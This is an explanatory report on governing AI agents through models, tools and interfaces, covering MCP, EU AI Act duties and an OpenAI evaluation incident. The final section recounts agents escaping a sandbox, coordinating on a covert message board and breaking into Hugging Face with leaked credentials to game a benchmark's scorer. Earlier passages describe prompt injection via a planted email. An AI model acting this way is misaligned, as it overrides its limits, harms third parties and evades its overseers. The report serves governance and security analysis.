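# Governing AI agents through the model, the tools or the interfaces

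## The model, the tools and the interfaces of an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with limited human supervision. It works in a loop, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes the loop as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating until the task is done or the agent needs a person's input. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models write and run code, manage files and complete tasks across several applications. Definitions of an agent differ more in wording than in substance. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven definitions from computer science and define agents as systems capable of complex goal-directed action "with limited external control".

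Governing an agent means setting and enforcing rules on what it may do. A rule can apply at any of three layers. The model is the trained network that decides what to do next, excluding the software around it. A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside the model, for example to send mail or run code. Interfaces are the points where the agent interacts with people and other parties' services. The choice of layer largely determines who has to act, because a developer trains the model, the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to use) usually picks the tools, and the owner of a website decides whether agents may access it.

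### One request from start to finish

Suppose an employee types "reschedule my meeting and tell the client" into an assistant at work. She types into a window that is part of the user interface, the screens and controls through which a person instructs, watches, approves or stops an agent. Her request goes first to the harness, the software that passes the model its context, executes its tool calls and can enforce rules on them. The harness adds standing instructions and a list of available tools, such as ones that read the calendar, change it and send email. For each tool, the model receives a name, a plain-language description and a schema that lists its inputs, which for the email tool would be a recipient, a subject and a message. The model does not receive the tool's code.

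The model next produces a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The calendar has not changed yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own"; the customer's application or Anthropic's servers run the operation and return the result. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement for OpenAI's models in five steps: the application sends the prompt with a list of tools, receives a tool call, executes the code, sends back the output, and receives either a final answer or more calls. In the example, one call reads the calendar and returns the time of the meeting and the client's name, another moves the meeting, and another sends the mail. Ordinary software can inspect each call and refuse it before it runs.

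Rules on tools apply in that gap. Anthropic's products let a user set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". In the company's example, a user lets Claude read a calendar freely but wants to approve any invitation before it goes out. Under similar settings, the employee's assistant would look up the meeting without asking, but would hold the email to the client until she approved it.

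Another company often runs the calendar and the mailbox, and it can still refuse the request after she approves it. A service interface is the point where someone else's website, app or API admits or refuses an agent. (An API, or application programming interface, is an entry point for programs.) The calendar company checks the request's credential. It may refuse because the credential has expired or only allows reading, or because the company does not want agents using its service. If it accepts, the result goes back through the harness to the model, which writes a closing message saying that the meeting is now on Thursday and the client knows. This message is only the model's account of the change, so the employee would have to open the calendar or a log to confirm it.

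### The Model Context Protocol and planted instructions

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard by which a server offers tools to any compatible agent. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that a common standard was needed because developers had to write a separate connection for each data source. Anthropic announced MCP in November 2024 and has since donated it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. The current version dates from 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the developer kits, four times the level at the start of the year. The number of tools has also grown, and one UK count reached 177,000.

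MCP divides the work between a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the application that contains the agent. It opens a separate client for each server, and the client requests the server's list of tools, passes on the model's calls and returns the results. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host that enforces security policy and consent and keeps the full conversation, so that a mail server, for example, receives only the information it needs to send the mail.

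The standard is stricter for servers than for the applications that face users. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate inputs, apply access controls and limit the rate of calls. It only recommends that applications let a person deny a call, ask for confirmation before sensitive operations, show the inputs before sending them and log tool use. The protocol prescribes no particular form of user interaction, so one product may ask before sending every email and another far less often, and both can still use MCP.

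Connecting an agent to outside material also exposes it to prompt injection, in which the model treats text planted in that material as an instruction. The client's last email might contain a line telling the assistant to forward ten recent messages to an outside address, and the employee may never see it. Liu, in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report from the United Nations University Institute in Macau, lists web pages, email bodies, attachments and the responses of MCP tools among the possible carriers. He cites the InjecAgent benchmark, in which such attacks succeeded against a GPT-4 agent in 24% of cases, and nearly twice as often with more forceful wording. GPT-4 is an old model, and the figure is no guide to current ones, but Anthropic, which trains its models to recognise injections and monitors traffic for them, writes that its safeguards together "are not a guarantee".

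Since nobody can guarantee that the model will resist, deployers also limit what a deceived model could reach. Least privilege means granting only the access a task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. To reschedule one meeting, the agent needs to change one calendar and write to one client, and both rights can lapse when the task ends. The planted line about ten messages would then fail because the mail tool accepts only the client as a recipient. Both major conventions allow this. OpenAI offers a setting that restricts the model's calls to a subset of the listed tools, and an MCP server may show each caller only the tools it is authorised to use.

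### Where different authors draw the lines

Sources differ in how they divide up an agent. Anthropic lists four components: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment, which covers where the agent runs and which files, websites and systems it can reach. Liu describes eight layers, with the model at the bottom and the interfaces at the top, and puts MCP servers among the tools. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, a study of 22 agent systems, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) classify possible interventions rather than components. Their categories are safeguards inside the system (the model and the software around it), agent infrastructure outside it (such as identifiers and protocols) and the user interface.

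Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents by autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how far an agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality, rather than dividing them into components. A regulator could use such a profile to decide how strict to be with a given agent, but it is less useful for deciding where in the system a rule should apply.

Most of the confusion comes from the word "interface". The Model Context Protocol project compares its standard to a USB-C port, a wiki article titled *Model Context Protocol* calls it a "universal interface", and Anthropic uses the same word for a tool's schema. All three descriptions fit the engineering sense of the word, which is any agreed point of contact. For governance, it matters more who controls that point of contact. From here on, a tool is on the agent's side and a service interface is on the other party's side.

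An MCP server can belong to the tools or to the interfaces, because it may be a local program or a remote service. If the employer runs the calendar server on its own machines, the server is part of the tool, and the employer can restrict or remove it. If the calendar company runs the server, the employer can still remove the tool from the agent's list, but the server is a service interface, and the calendar company decides who can access it. A web search that Anthropic runs for its customers counts as a tool because the agent's supplier controls it, but the websites it fetches do not count as tools.

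The harness is not a fourth layer in this scheme, although Liu would govern it separately. A rule that the harness enforces belongs to the layer it governs. For example, a ban on sending mail is a rule on tools, and a mandatory approval screen is a rule on the user interface. This keeps the scheme simple but has a drawback, because the harness also affects how well a model performs. On a benchmark of long tasks that Liu cites, GPT-5.4 scored 48.4% in one harness and 56.8% in another, a difference that a test of the model alone would have missed.

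### The instruments

Seven instruments recur in laws, company policies and product settings.

| Instrument | What it does | Who usually applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Tests what a model can do, including the harm it could cause | Developer or outside evaluator |
| Release restriction | Limits who may use a model, or which of its functions they get | Developer |
| Permission | States which actions an agent may take, on which resources and under which conditions | Deployer or user |
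| Access control | Checks each request against the permissions and blocks what they do not allow | Deployer on the agent's side, service owner on the other |
| Activity log | Records what an agent did, when, with which tool and on whose behalf | Deployer or service owner |
| Agent identifier | Tells a service which agent is acting and for whom | Developer or deployer issues it, service owner checks it |
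| Approval request | Holds an action until a person allows or refuses it | User, through the harness |

Several of these measures are weak on their own. A permission written only in the model's instructions holds only if the model obeys them, and prompt injection aims to make it disobey. Access control enforces the permission whatever the model proposes. An identifier has no effect at a service that never checks it. A log doesn't stop an action under way, but without one the employer may be unable to tell afterwards whether the model, a planted email or the employee herself caused a wrong message.

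### An illustration with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how measures at different layers can reduce the same risk. The numbers are made up for the purpose. Let N be the number of tasks in which the agent can send mail, p the chance of a wrong action in a task, h the harm from one wrong action, and d the chance that someone or something stops it in time. Then

Expected loss = N × p × h × (1 − d)

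If an agent performs 10,000 tasks and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of attempting a wrong action on each, it will make ten wrong attempts on average. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being stopped, an average of four will get through. At $500 of harm each, the expected loss is $2,000.

| Change | Layer | N | p | h | d | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 10,000 | 0.001 | $500 | 0.6 | $2,000 |
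| Better model, half the errors | Model | 10,000 | 0.0005 | $500 | 0.6 | $1,000 |
| Mail tool in only 20% of tasks | Tools | 2,000 | 0.001 | $500 | 0.6 | $400 |
| Better approval screen | User interface | 10,000 | 0.001 | $500 | 0.9 | $500 |

The tool restriction reduces the loss most here only because of the numbers chosen. Halving N, p or h halves the loss in each case, so the choice in practice depends on how far a deployer can reduce each factor and with what drawbacks. The formula omits the main drawback of the tool restriction, which is that the agent can no longer write to anyone in 8,000 tasks, including some whose purpose was to do so. The value of p also covers a whole task, which may contain many steps. Liu calculates that an agent with 99% reliability per step completes 100 steps without error only about 37% of the time, if the errors are independent.

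The formula's weak point is that it multiplies averages as if the factors were independent. Suppose that of the ten wrong mails, nine would cost $100 each and one would cost $4,100, so that the average is still $500. An approval screen that stops six of the ten has d = 0.6 whichever six it stops, but the loss is $4,400 if all six are $100 mistakes and $400 if they include the $4,100 one. Planted text makes the larger loss more likely, because an attacker who aims for a costly action has an incentive to make it look routine on the approval screen.

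The number of tasks can also affect d. Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated approval prompts, so a screen that catches 90% of errors when it appears rarely may catch a much smaller share when it appears 10,000 times. Restricting the mail tool could therefore also make the approval screen more effective, because the screen would appear less often.

The formula also treats the list of possible actions as fixed. It counts tasks in which the agent has the mail tool, but an agent that can use a browser may send the message from the employee's webmail, and one that can run code may find another way to send it. The official list is not fixed either, since an MCP server may change the tools it offers over time. If a deployer withdrew the mail tool from 8,000 tasks, N would fall to 2,000 in the formula, but the true figure would depend on what else the agent could use to send the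 message.

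## The EU AI Act: rules attached to models and systems

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act governs the development, sale and use of AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with duties that start in stages. Like EU product-safety law, it bans a few practices outright and requires sellers to check risky products before selling them. It also covers companies outside Europe that put AI on the EU market or whose systems produce output for use there. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of the Act by Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, recounts that legislators added rules for general-purpose models, which power chatbots and agents, only late in the negotiations. The Act's heaviest duties therefore have separate triggers for models and systems.

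The European Commission applies the Act's rules for models and its rules for systems to agents, which are not a separate category in the Act. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Commission reasons that an agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose model and will also count as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. Most duties fall on providers, who put a model or a system on the market, and fewer fall on deployers. One company can provide both the model and the system, as Anthropic does with Claude.

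### Models: a threshold of training compute

The Act imposes extra duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The *Article 55* page of the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact comes from the models' reach or from their effects on health, safety, rights or society, and the risk can spread along the chain of companies that build on them.

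The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. For language models, a common approximation is

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and the tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. Twice as many parameters would bring it to 1.8 × 10^25. The calculation leaves out the tools the model will later use, as well as the computing it needs once people run it.

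A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. The provider may then contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission writes that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive for a designation. The resulting duties still fall on the model's provider.

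Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour), and to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Anyone who steals a model's parameters can run it without the safeguards its developer put around it.

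### What the Code of Practice adds on agents

Article 55 is short, and a Code of Practice supplies the detail. More than a thousand stakeholders took part in nine months of drafting before the Code was published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code is presumed to comply with the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta has refused to sign.

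Under the Code, every provider of a systemic-risk model must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which humans can no longer effectively oversee a model's behaviour. The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for what the assessment may have missed and for later gains in capability. If the risk is too high, the provider must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

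The Code requires evaluations that bring out what a model can do in practice, including when it is part of a larger system with tools or scaffolding (software that lets a model plan and act over many steps). Testing it only with single questions and answers would therefore not be enough. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a long assignment, such as handling customer requests, during which evaluators watch for unintended actions as conditions change.

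On autonomy, the provider must consider whether the model can adapt and learn, evade human oversight or collude with other AI systems, and how much oversight it will have in use. On integration, the Code requires the provider to consider how capabilities will appear in deployment and to keep monitoring after release, using incident reports and user feedback. Possible safeguards include access controls, staged release and limits on the actions a system can take. The Code also mentions measures for agents in general, such as ways to identify them and protocols they can use to communicate with each other.

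The Code lists measures for agents but makes none compulsory, and each provider judges which are suitable and necessary. Gardhouse and colleagues found no specific provisions on emergency stops or oversight protocols for agents. They think the Code works better against a model that does one harmful thing on request than against an agent that gradually adopts bad strategies over a long task.

The Act also requires all providers of general-purpose models, with or without systemic risk, to give companies that build on these models a "good understanding" of what the models can and cannot do. A company that receives only general caveats has few ways to demand more detail.

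### Systems: the intended purpose

Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one (Annex I lists the product laws), or if its intended purpose falls in one of the eight areas of Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The power of the model does not affect this classification. The Agentic AI Foundation's guide *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* contrasts an agent that summarises internal documents, which may have few duties, with one that screens job applicants, which may be high-risk.

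The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, make it accurate and robust, design it so that people can oversee and stop it, and register it in an EU database.

Article 6 is hard to apply to general assistants because they have no single purpose. Draft guidelines published by the Commission in May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if such uses remain feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The draft would also prevent companies from avoiding the rules by dividing a system into parts. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the draft, authorities would assess agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose as one system, and human involvement would not lower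 its risk class.

Borderline cases will remain. A legal agent that analyses leases has no obvious place in Annex III, but during a lawsuit it may do something close to evaluating evidence for a court. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a March 2023 study by the appliedAI Initiative in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The Act's text was not yet final then, so the share may be different today. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reports that the consultation on the draft guidelines closed on 23 July and that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

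### A general assistant gains a payment tool

Suppose a small company builds a general assistant on another firm's model, which took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. At first the assistant answers questions and reads calendars, and the company excludes high-risk uses in all its documents. Some months later, the company connects a payment tool from a third firm so that the assistant can book trains and pay bills for users. Then a town council, against the company's terms, uses the assistant to decide who receives housing support and to pay the money out.

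| Duty | At first | With the payment tool | Deciding on housing support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider evaluates the model and reduces systemic risks | Yes | Yes, unchanged | Yes, unchanged |
| People learn that they are dealing with an AI | Yes | Yes, unchanged | Yes, unchanged |
| High-risk duties for the system | No | No | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Written agreement with the supplier of the payment tool | No such supplier | No | Yes, from the same date, unless the tool is free and open source |

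The payment tool makes the possible harm much greater, because a planted instruction that once produced a wrong answer can now empty an account. The list of duties stays the same, since the model and its training compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP are unchanged and paying for a train ticket falls in none of the eight areas. The model's provider should already have tested the model with tools, but it may not know about this one.

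The duty of disclosure stays the same too. A Greek outlet, InfoCom, reports in *Η Κομισιόν εκδίδει οδηγίες για τις υποχρεώσεις διαφάνειας της ΤΝ* (2026) that the Commission's guidelines of July 2026 include agents among the systems that must identify themselves as AI from the start of the first interaction, unless this is obvious. The duty does not cover communication between machines, so the assistant must identify itself to its user but not to the bank's API. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities also applied from the beginning. They arguably matter more once the assistant can spend its user's money as well as talk.

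When the council takes over, the assistant's purpose changes. It now falls under access to essential services, one of the areas listed in Annex III, and would be high-risk even if a clerk made the payments by hand. Under Article 25(1)(c), whoever changes a system's purpose in this way becomes its provider, so the council takes on all the duties of a high-risk provider. The Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act adopted in 2026, requires the original provider to help with documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The small company did specify this, so the council would have to prove the assistant's safety without a right to its technical documents.

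Other laws apply in the meantime. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists data protection, cybersecurity and product liability among agent providers' other obligations. A user who loses money through an agent may have a claim under one of these laws, although the AI Act gives private persons no right to sue.

### Risk from tools, permissions and surroundings

The payment tool illustrates Gardhouse and colleagues' central criticism of the Act. They call it "artifact-centric" because it regulates models and systems as discrete objects whose risks a provider can identify before the sale. They argue that an agent's risk depends on the tools it can reach, the permissions it has and the environment it works in, all of which can change after the sale.

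The opening example is a small shop that Anthropic had Claude run in its offices. The first attempt lost money, but the shop did much better with improved models and a second agent as "CEO". The same system then went to the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This is a single anecdote with trivial stakes, but it supports the argument because the model and the tools stayed the same and only the surroundings changed.

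The criticism matters for deployers, who usually choose the agent's tools and permissions. The Act requires deployers of a high-risk system to keep logs, monitor the system, follow its instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act does not clearly require deployers to carry out the oversight measures the provider specifies. Outside the high-risk class, a deployer that gives its agent access to a bank account takes on no new duty under the Act.

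Toolmakers are neither model providers nor system providers, and the Act involves them mainly through contracts. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" for it to make a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) likewise reads the paragraph as covering any third-party supplier. *Regulating AI Agents* cites Article 24(4) for the model terms of such contracts, but the correct reference is Article 25(4), as the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page confirms.

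The Act therefore covers toolmakers, although they fall outside its main categories. Article 25(4) constrains them only weakly. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, may recommend standard terms but cannot impose them. It also exempts suppliers who publish a tool under a free and open-source licence, so the author of a free MCP server for payments would have no obligations to the council under it.

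Fragmented responsibility also makes incidents harder to report. Providers must report a serious incident once they can establish a causal link to their system or model. If the assistant pays the wrong account, the cause could be the model, a misleading tool description, an overly broad permission or a planted email, and a different party may hold the evidence for each. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office pool the information it already receives. They would also draw more on contract, tort and financial law, which already govern the places where agents act. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, want to move oversight to the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and their tools.

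Calling the Act artifact-centric somewhat overstates its focus on models and systems. The Code requires evaluators to test models with tools, and the draft guidelines consider connected agents as a whole. Adding a tool to a system already classed as high-risk could also count as a substantial modification, which would make whoever added it the provider under Article 25(1)(b). But most agents can gain access to money, mail or a company's files without any of this applying.

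### The case for rules on models

Regulators can reach model developers far more easily than anyone else in the chain. According to an earlier European Commission Q&A page, the models with systemic risk come from "a handful of companies". The Code has 24 signatories, whereas the UK count includes 177,000 tools. A safeguard inside a model also applies to every product built on it, including products from small firms that no authority will ever inspect.

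Some hazards are the same in every use. A model that reproduces sensitive training data will do so in a travel assistant and in a hospital, and Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the model's provider can prevent this more reliably than each downstream company can separately. The same holds for prohibited content. They think providers also have far more influence over deliberate misuse than deployers do, because providers decide when to release a capability and who may use it. A deployer's permissions offer no protection if someone steals the model itself.

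Another advantage of the compute threshold is that a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training ends, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. The threshold's weakness is that training is no longer the only source of capability. Ansari (2026) gives an illustrative example in *Beyond Training*. A capability might take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can reason for longer or make many attempts. The second model would use a tenth of the training compute set by the EU threshold. The Commission could still designate such a model, but it would first have to identify it. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are useful as a first screen but insufficient by themselves.

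### One coding task, six sets of tools

The Code requires providers to test models with tools, but a model can work with very different sets of them. *The Devil Is in the Interface*, a Microsoft study by Xu, Saghir and colleagues, examined the effect of the interface, which is the form in which a model receives its tools. Coding agents were given issues to fix in software repositories through six interfaces, which offered similar information and actions but organised and presented them differently. The experiment covered three agents and 11,700 runs.

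The simplest setup gave the agent only a bash tool, which runs typed commands on a computer. More structured tools for the same basic operations made repeated attempts more consistent than bash alone did. A search tool that accepted ordinary language led agents to explore more of the repository and raised their access to relevant files by more than 11%. Agents that could act by writing Python code performed about as well with 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens. Tools for writing down intermediate reasoning had little effect.

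An evaluator who recorded only the success rate would have missed much of this. The saving in tokens matters when an evaluation has a fixed budget. A budget that covers ten attempts with the simplest arrangement covers 22 if each attempt uses 56.3% fewer tokens. Suppose that each attempt at a dangerous task has a 5% chance of success and that the attempts are independent. The probability of at least one success is then 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, for ten attempts and 68% for 22. The 5% is invented, and nobody has shown that the saving carries over from repairing software to other tasks, such as attacking it.

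A test with one set of tools therefore measures the model together with those tools. Providers could reduce the problem by testing several arrangements, including those their customers are likely to use, and publishing which ones they tested, but they could not test every arrangement a deployer might build later. Part of the Code's safety margin has to cover the untested ones. The study gives little help in deciding how large that part should be, because it measured how agents repair code, not how much harm they can do.

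### Triggers based on the developer

Two American states instead place their heavier duties on large developers, California through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York through the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Gardhouse and colleagues see this as a shift from regulating the artifact to regulating the company that makes it. Under this approach, a large developer cannot avoid the rules by describing its product's purpose more narrowly, and an authority does not have to decide whether a lease-reading agent counts as part of the administration of justice.

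The shift is only partial, at least in California. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU figure, and applies its heavier duties only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Gardhouse and colleagues also object that a small company can build or deploy a highly capable agent. The company with the payment assistant is an example. The Californian law might cover its supplier but would not cover the company itself, and connecting the payment tool would change nothing for either.

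### Dates and enforcement

The Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties for systems that deal with people, and enforcement powers for the Commission and national authorities |
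| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the areas in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products and safety components under Annex I |

For agents, this means that the model rules became enforceable in August 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates*), about sixteen months before the rules for most high-risk systems begin to apply. The AI Office supervises the models, and national market surveillance authorities supervise most systems. If one company makes both the model and the system, the Omnibus moves supervision of the system to the AI Office. The authorities can impose fines, take a product off the market and, in some circumstances, ask third parties to block the API through which people use a system.

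The Commission has started by questioning OpenAI and Anthropic in their role as model developers. In November 2026 it asked them for more information about that year's agent incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

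In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers call for the Commission to go further, up to fines and removal from the market. They object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. One of the groups is The Future Society, where Gardhouse and Oueslati are senior associates, so the letter and their paper are not independent.

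The AI Office is constrained by its capacity. It had 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units that also handle matters such as robotics and AI for social good. METR, a private evaluation organisation that works mainly on the risks of agents, employed 30. The Commission has since invited bids for technical assistance that includes evaluating the safety and security of agents. On 16 November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together industry and civil society, discussed agents as a possible subject for future advice.

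## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and the restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

The EU's rules for the most capable models depend on developers testing them for dangerous abilities. In July 2026, during a test of this kind, agents built on OpenAI's models left an isolated test environment and, without human instruction, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of agents mounting an attack without authorisation. It published a technical report on 26 August, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices preparing METR's report.

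### The task and the agents

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in computer security. Each task specifies a flaw in a program, and the agent has to turn it into a working attack and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack succeeded. The agents were told to use only the specified flaw and that any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI ran the tasks without the classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests in its products, to find out the most the models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with tools for running commands and code. It had no direct access to the internet, but it could install software through a package service that OpenAI hosted internally.

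Many of the tasks probably had no solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and its developers estimate that the intended route to a solution is closed for 30–40% of the targets. Of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other, 93% came from those 198. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as one that an OpenAI model had solved.

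On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. One agent with an impossible task found that it could leave text in the package service where other agents would see it, and some began to reply. METR counts about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market but here lacked its usual safeguards.

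### What the agents reached and who noticed

Between 10 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and gained the equivalent of administrator rights over a cluster of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that other companies build on. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own research network, where they held administrator rights over one cluster by 19 July.

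METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, whereas Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags, but they assumed from the benchmark's published paper that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results. A developer can guard against the theft of answers by keeping them offline, but removing every clue about how it grades is harder.

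Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials inside its network, and a day later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same event.

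OpenAI had missed several earlier signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken over the package service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, but the executives leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the discovery of the link to Hugging Face.

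METR's evidence is unusually direct because it includes about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning. But OpenAI chose the dates, excluded its safeguards from the inquiry and could redact the result. METR also had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR cannot rule out that the model misled it. The number of messages comes from a stored copy of the board, so it is more reliable than the account of motives.

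### Failures at each layer

At the model layer, the agents broke the limits of their task, and many recognised this. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Of 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, while a few refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the conduct partly to training that had rewarded agents for answers they reached in unintended ways. During one of the research model's training runs, agents probed surrounding systems increasingly often, and serious cases of unauthorised data sharing between agents also became more common.

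The agents also trusted each other too readily. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as authorisation. This resembles prompt injection, except that the text came from a fellow agent rather than an outside attacker.

At the tool layer, the package service did not isolate its users from one another, and it had its own internet connection. The agents used previously unknown flaws in the service to make connections that their sandboxes would have blocked. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It later estimated that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, although by then it knew what to look for.

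At the service interface, the agents looked like ordinary account holders because they used credentials that Hugging Face's users had left exposed on the public internet. An agent identifier would have made little difference, since an agent using someone else's credential does not present its own. A weakness in the processing of uploaded datasets then let the agents run code, and they spread through Hugging Face's clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face has since fixed the weakness, replaced the affected credentials and improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. These repairs work against any attacker, whichever model it uses.

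### Why a list of tools is a weak bound

A list of permitted tools does not limit what an agent can achieve by combining them. OpenAI had approved tools for running commands and installing packages, but none for messaging other agents or entering another company's servers.

Let T be the set of permitted tools, and R(T) everything an agent could bring about by calling them in some sequence. The agent is safely contained only if R(T) includes nothing unacceptable. Access control that looks up each call on the list checks only that the tool belongs to T, which is a much weaker condition. A deployer can review five tools in an afternoon, but there are 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences of 20 calls to those tools, even ignoring their inputs. A command line expands R(T) further because it can start almost any program on the machine.

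The software and its flaws determine R(T), so a better model finds more of R(T) but does not enlarge it. The same list can therefore work for one model and fail for its successor. OpenAI found a small example in its training records. An agent had to give a post on a test website a particular time stamp, but the page had no control for setting the time. The agent explored its surroundings, discovered that its browser had administrator rights and used them to change the time. OpenAI reports that the model received a positive reward in cases like this one.

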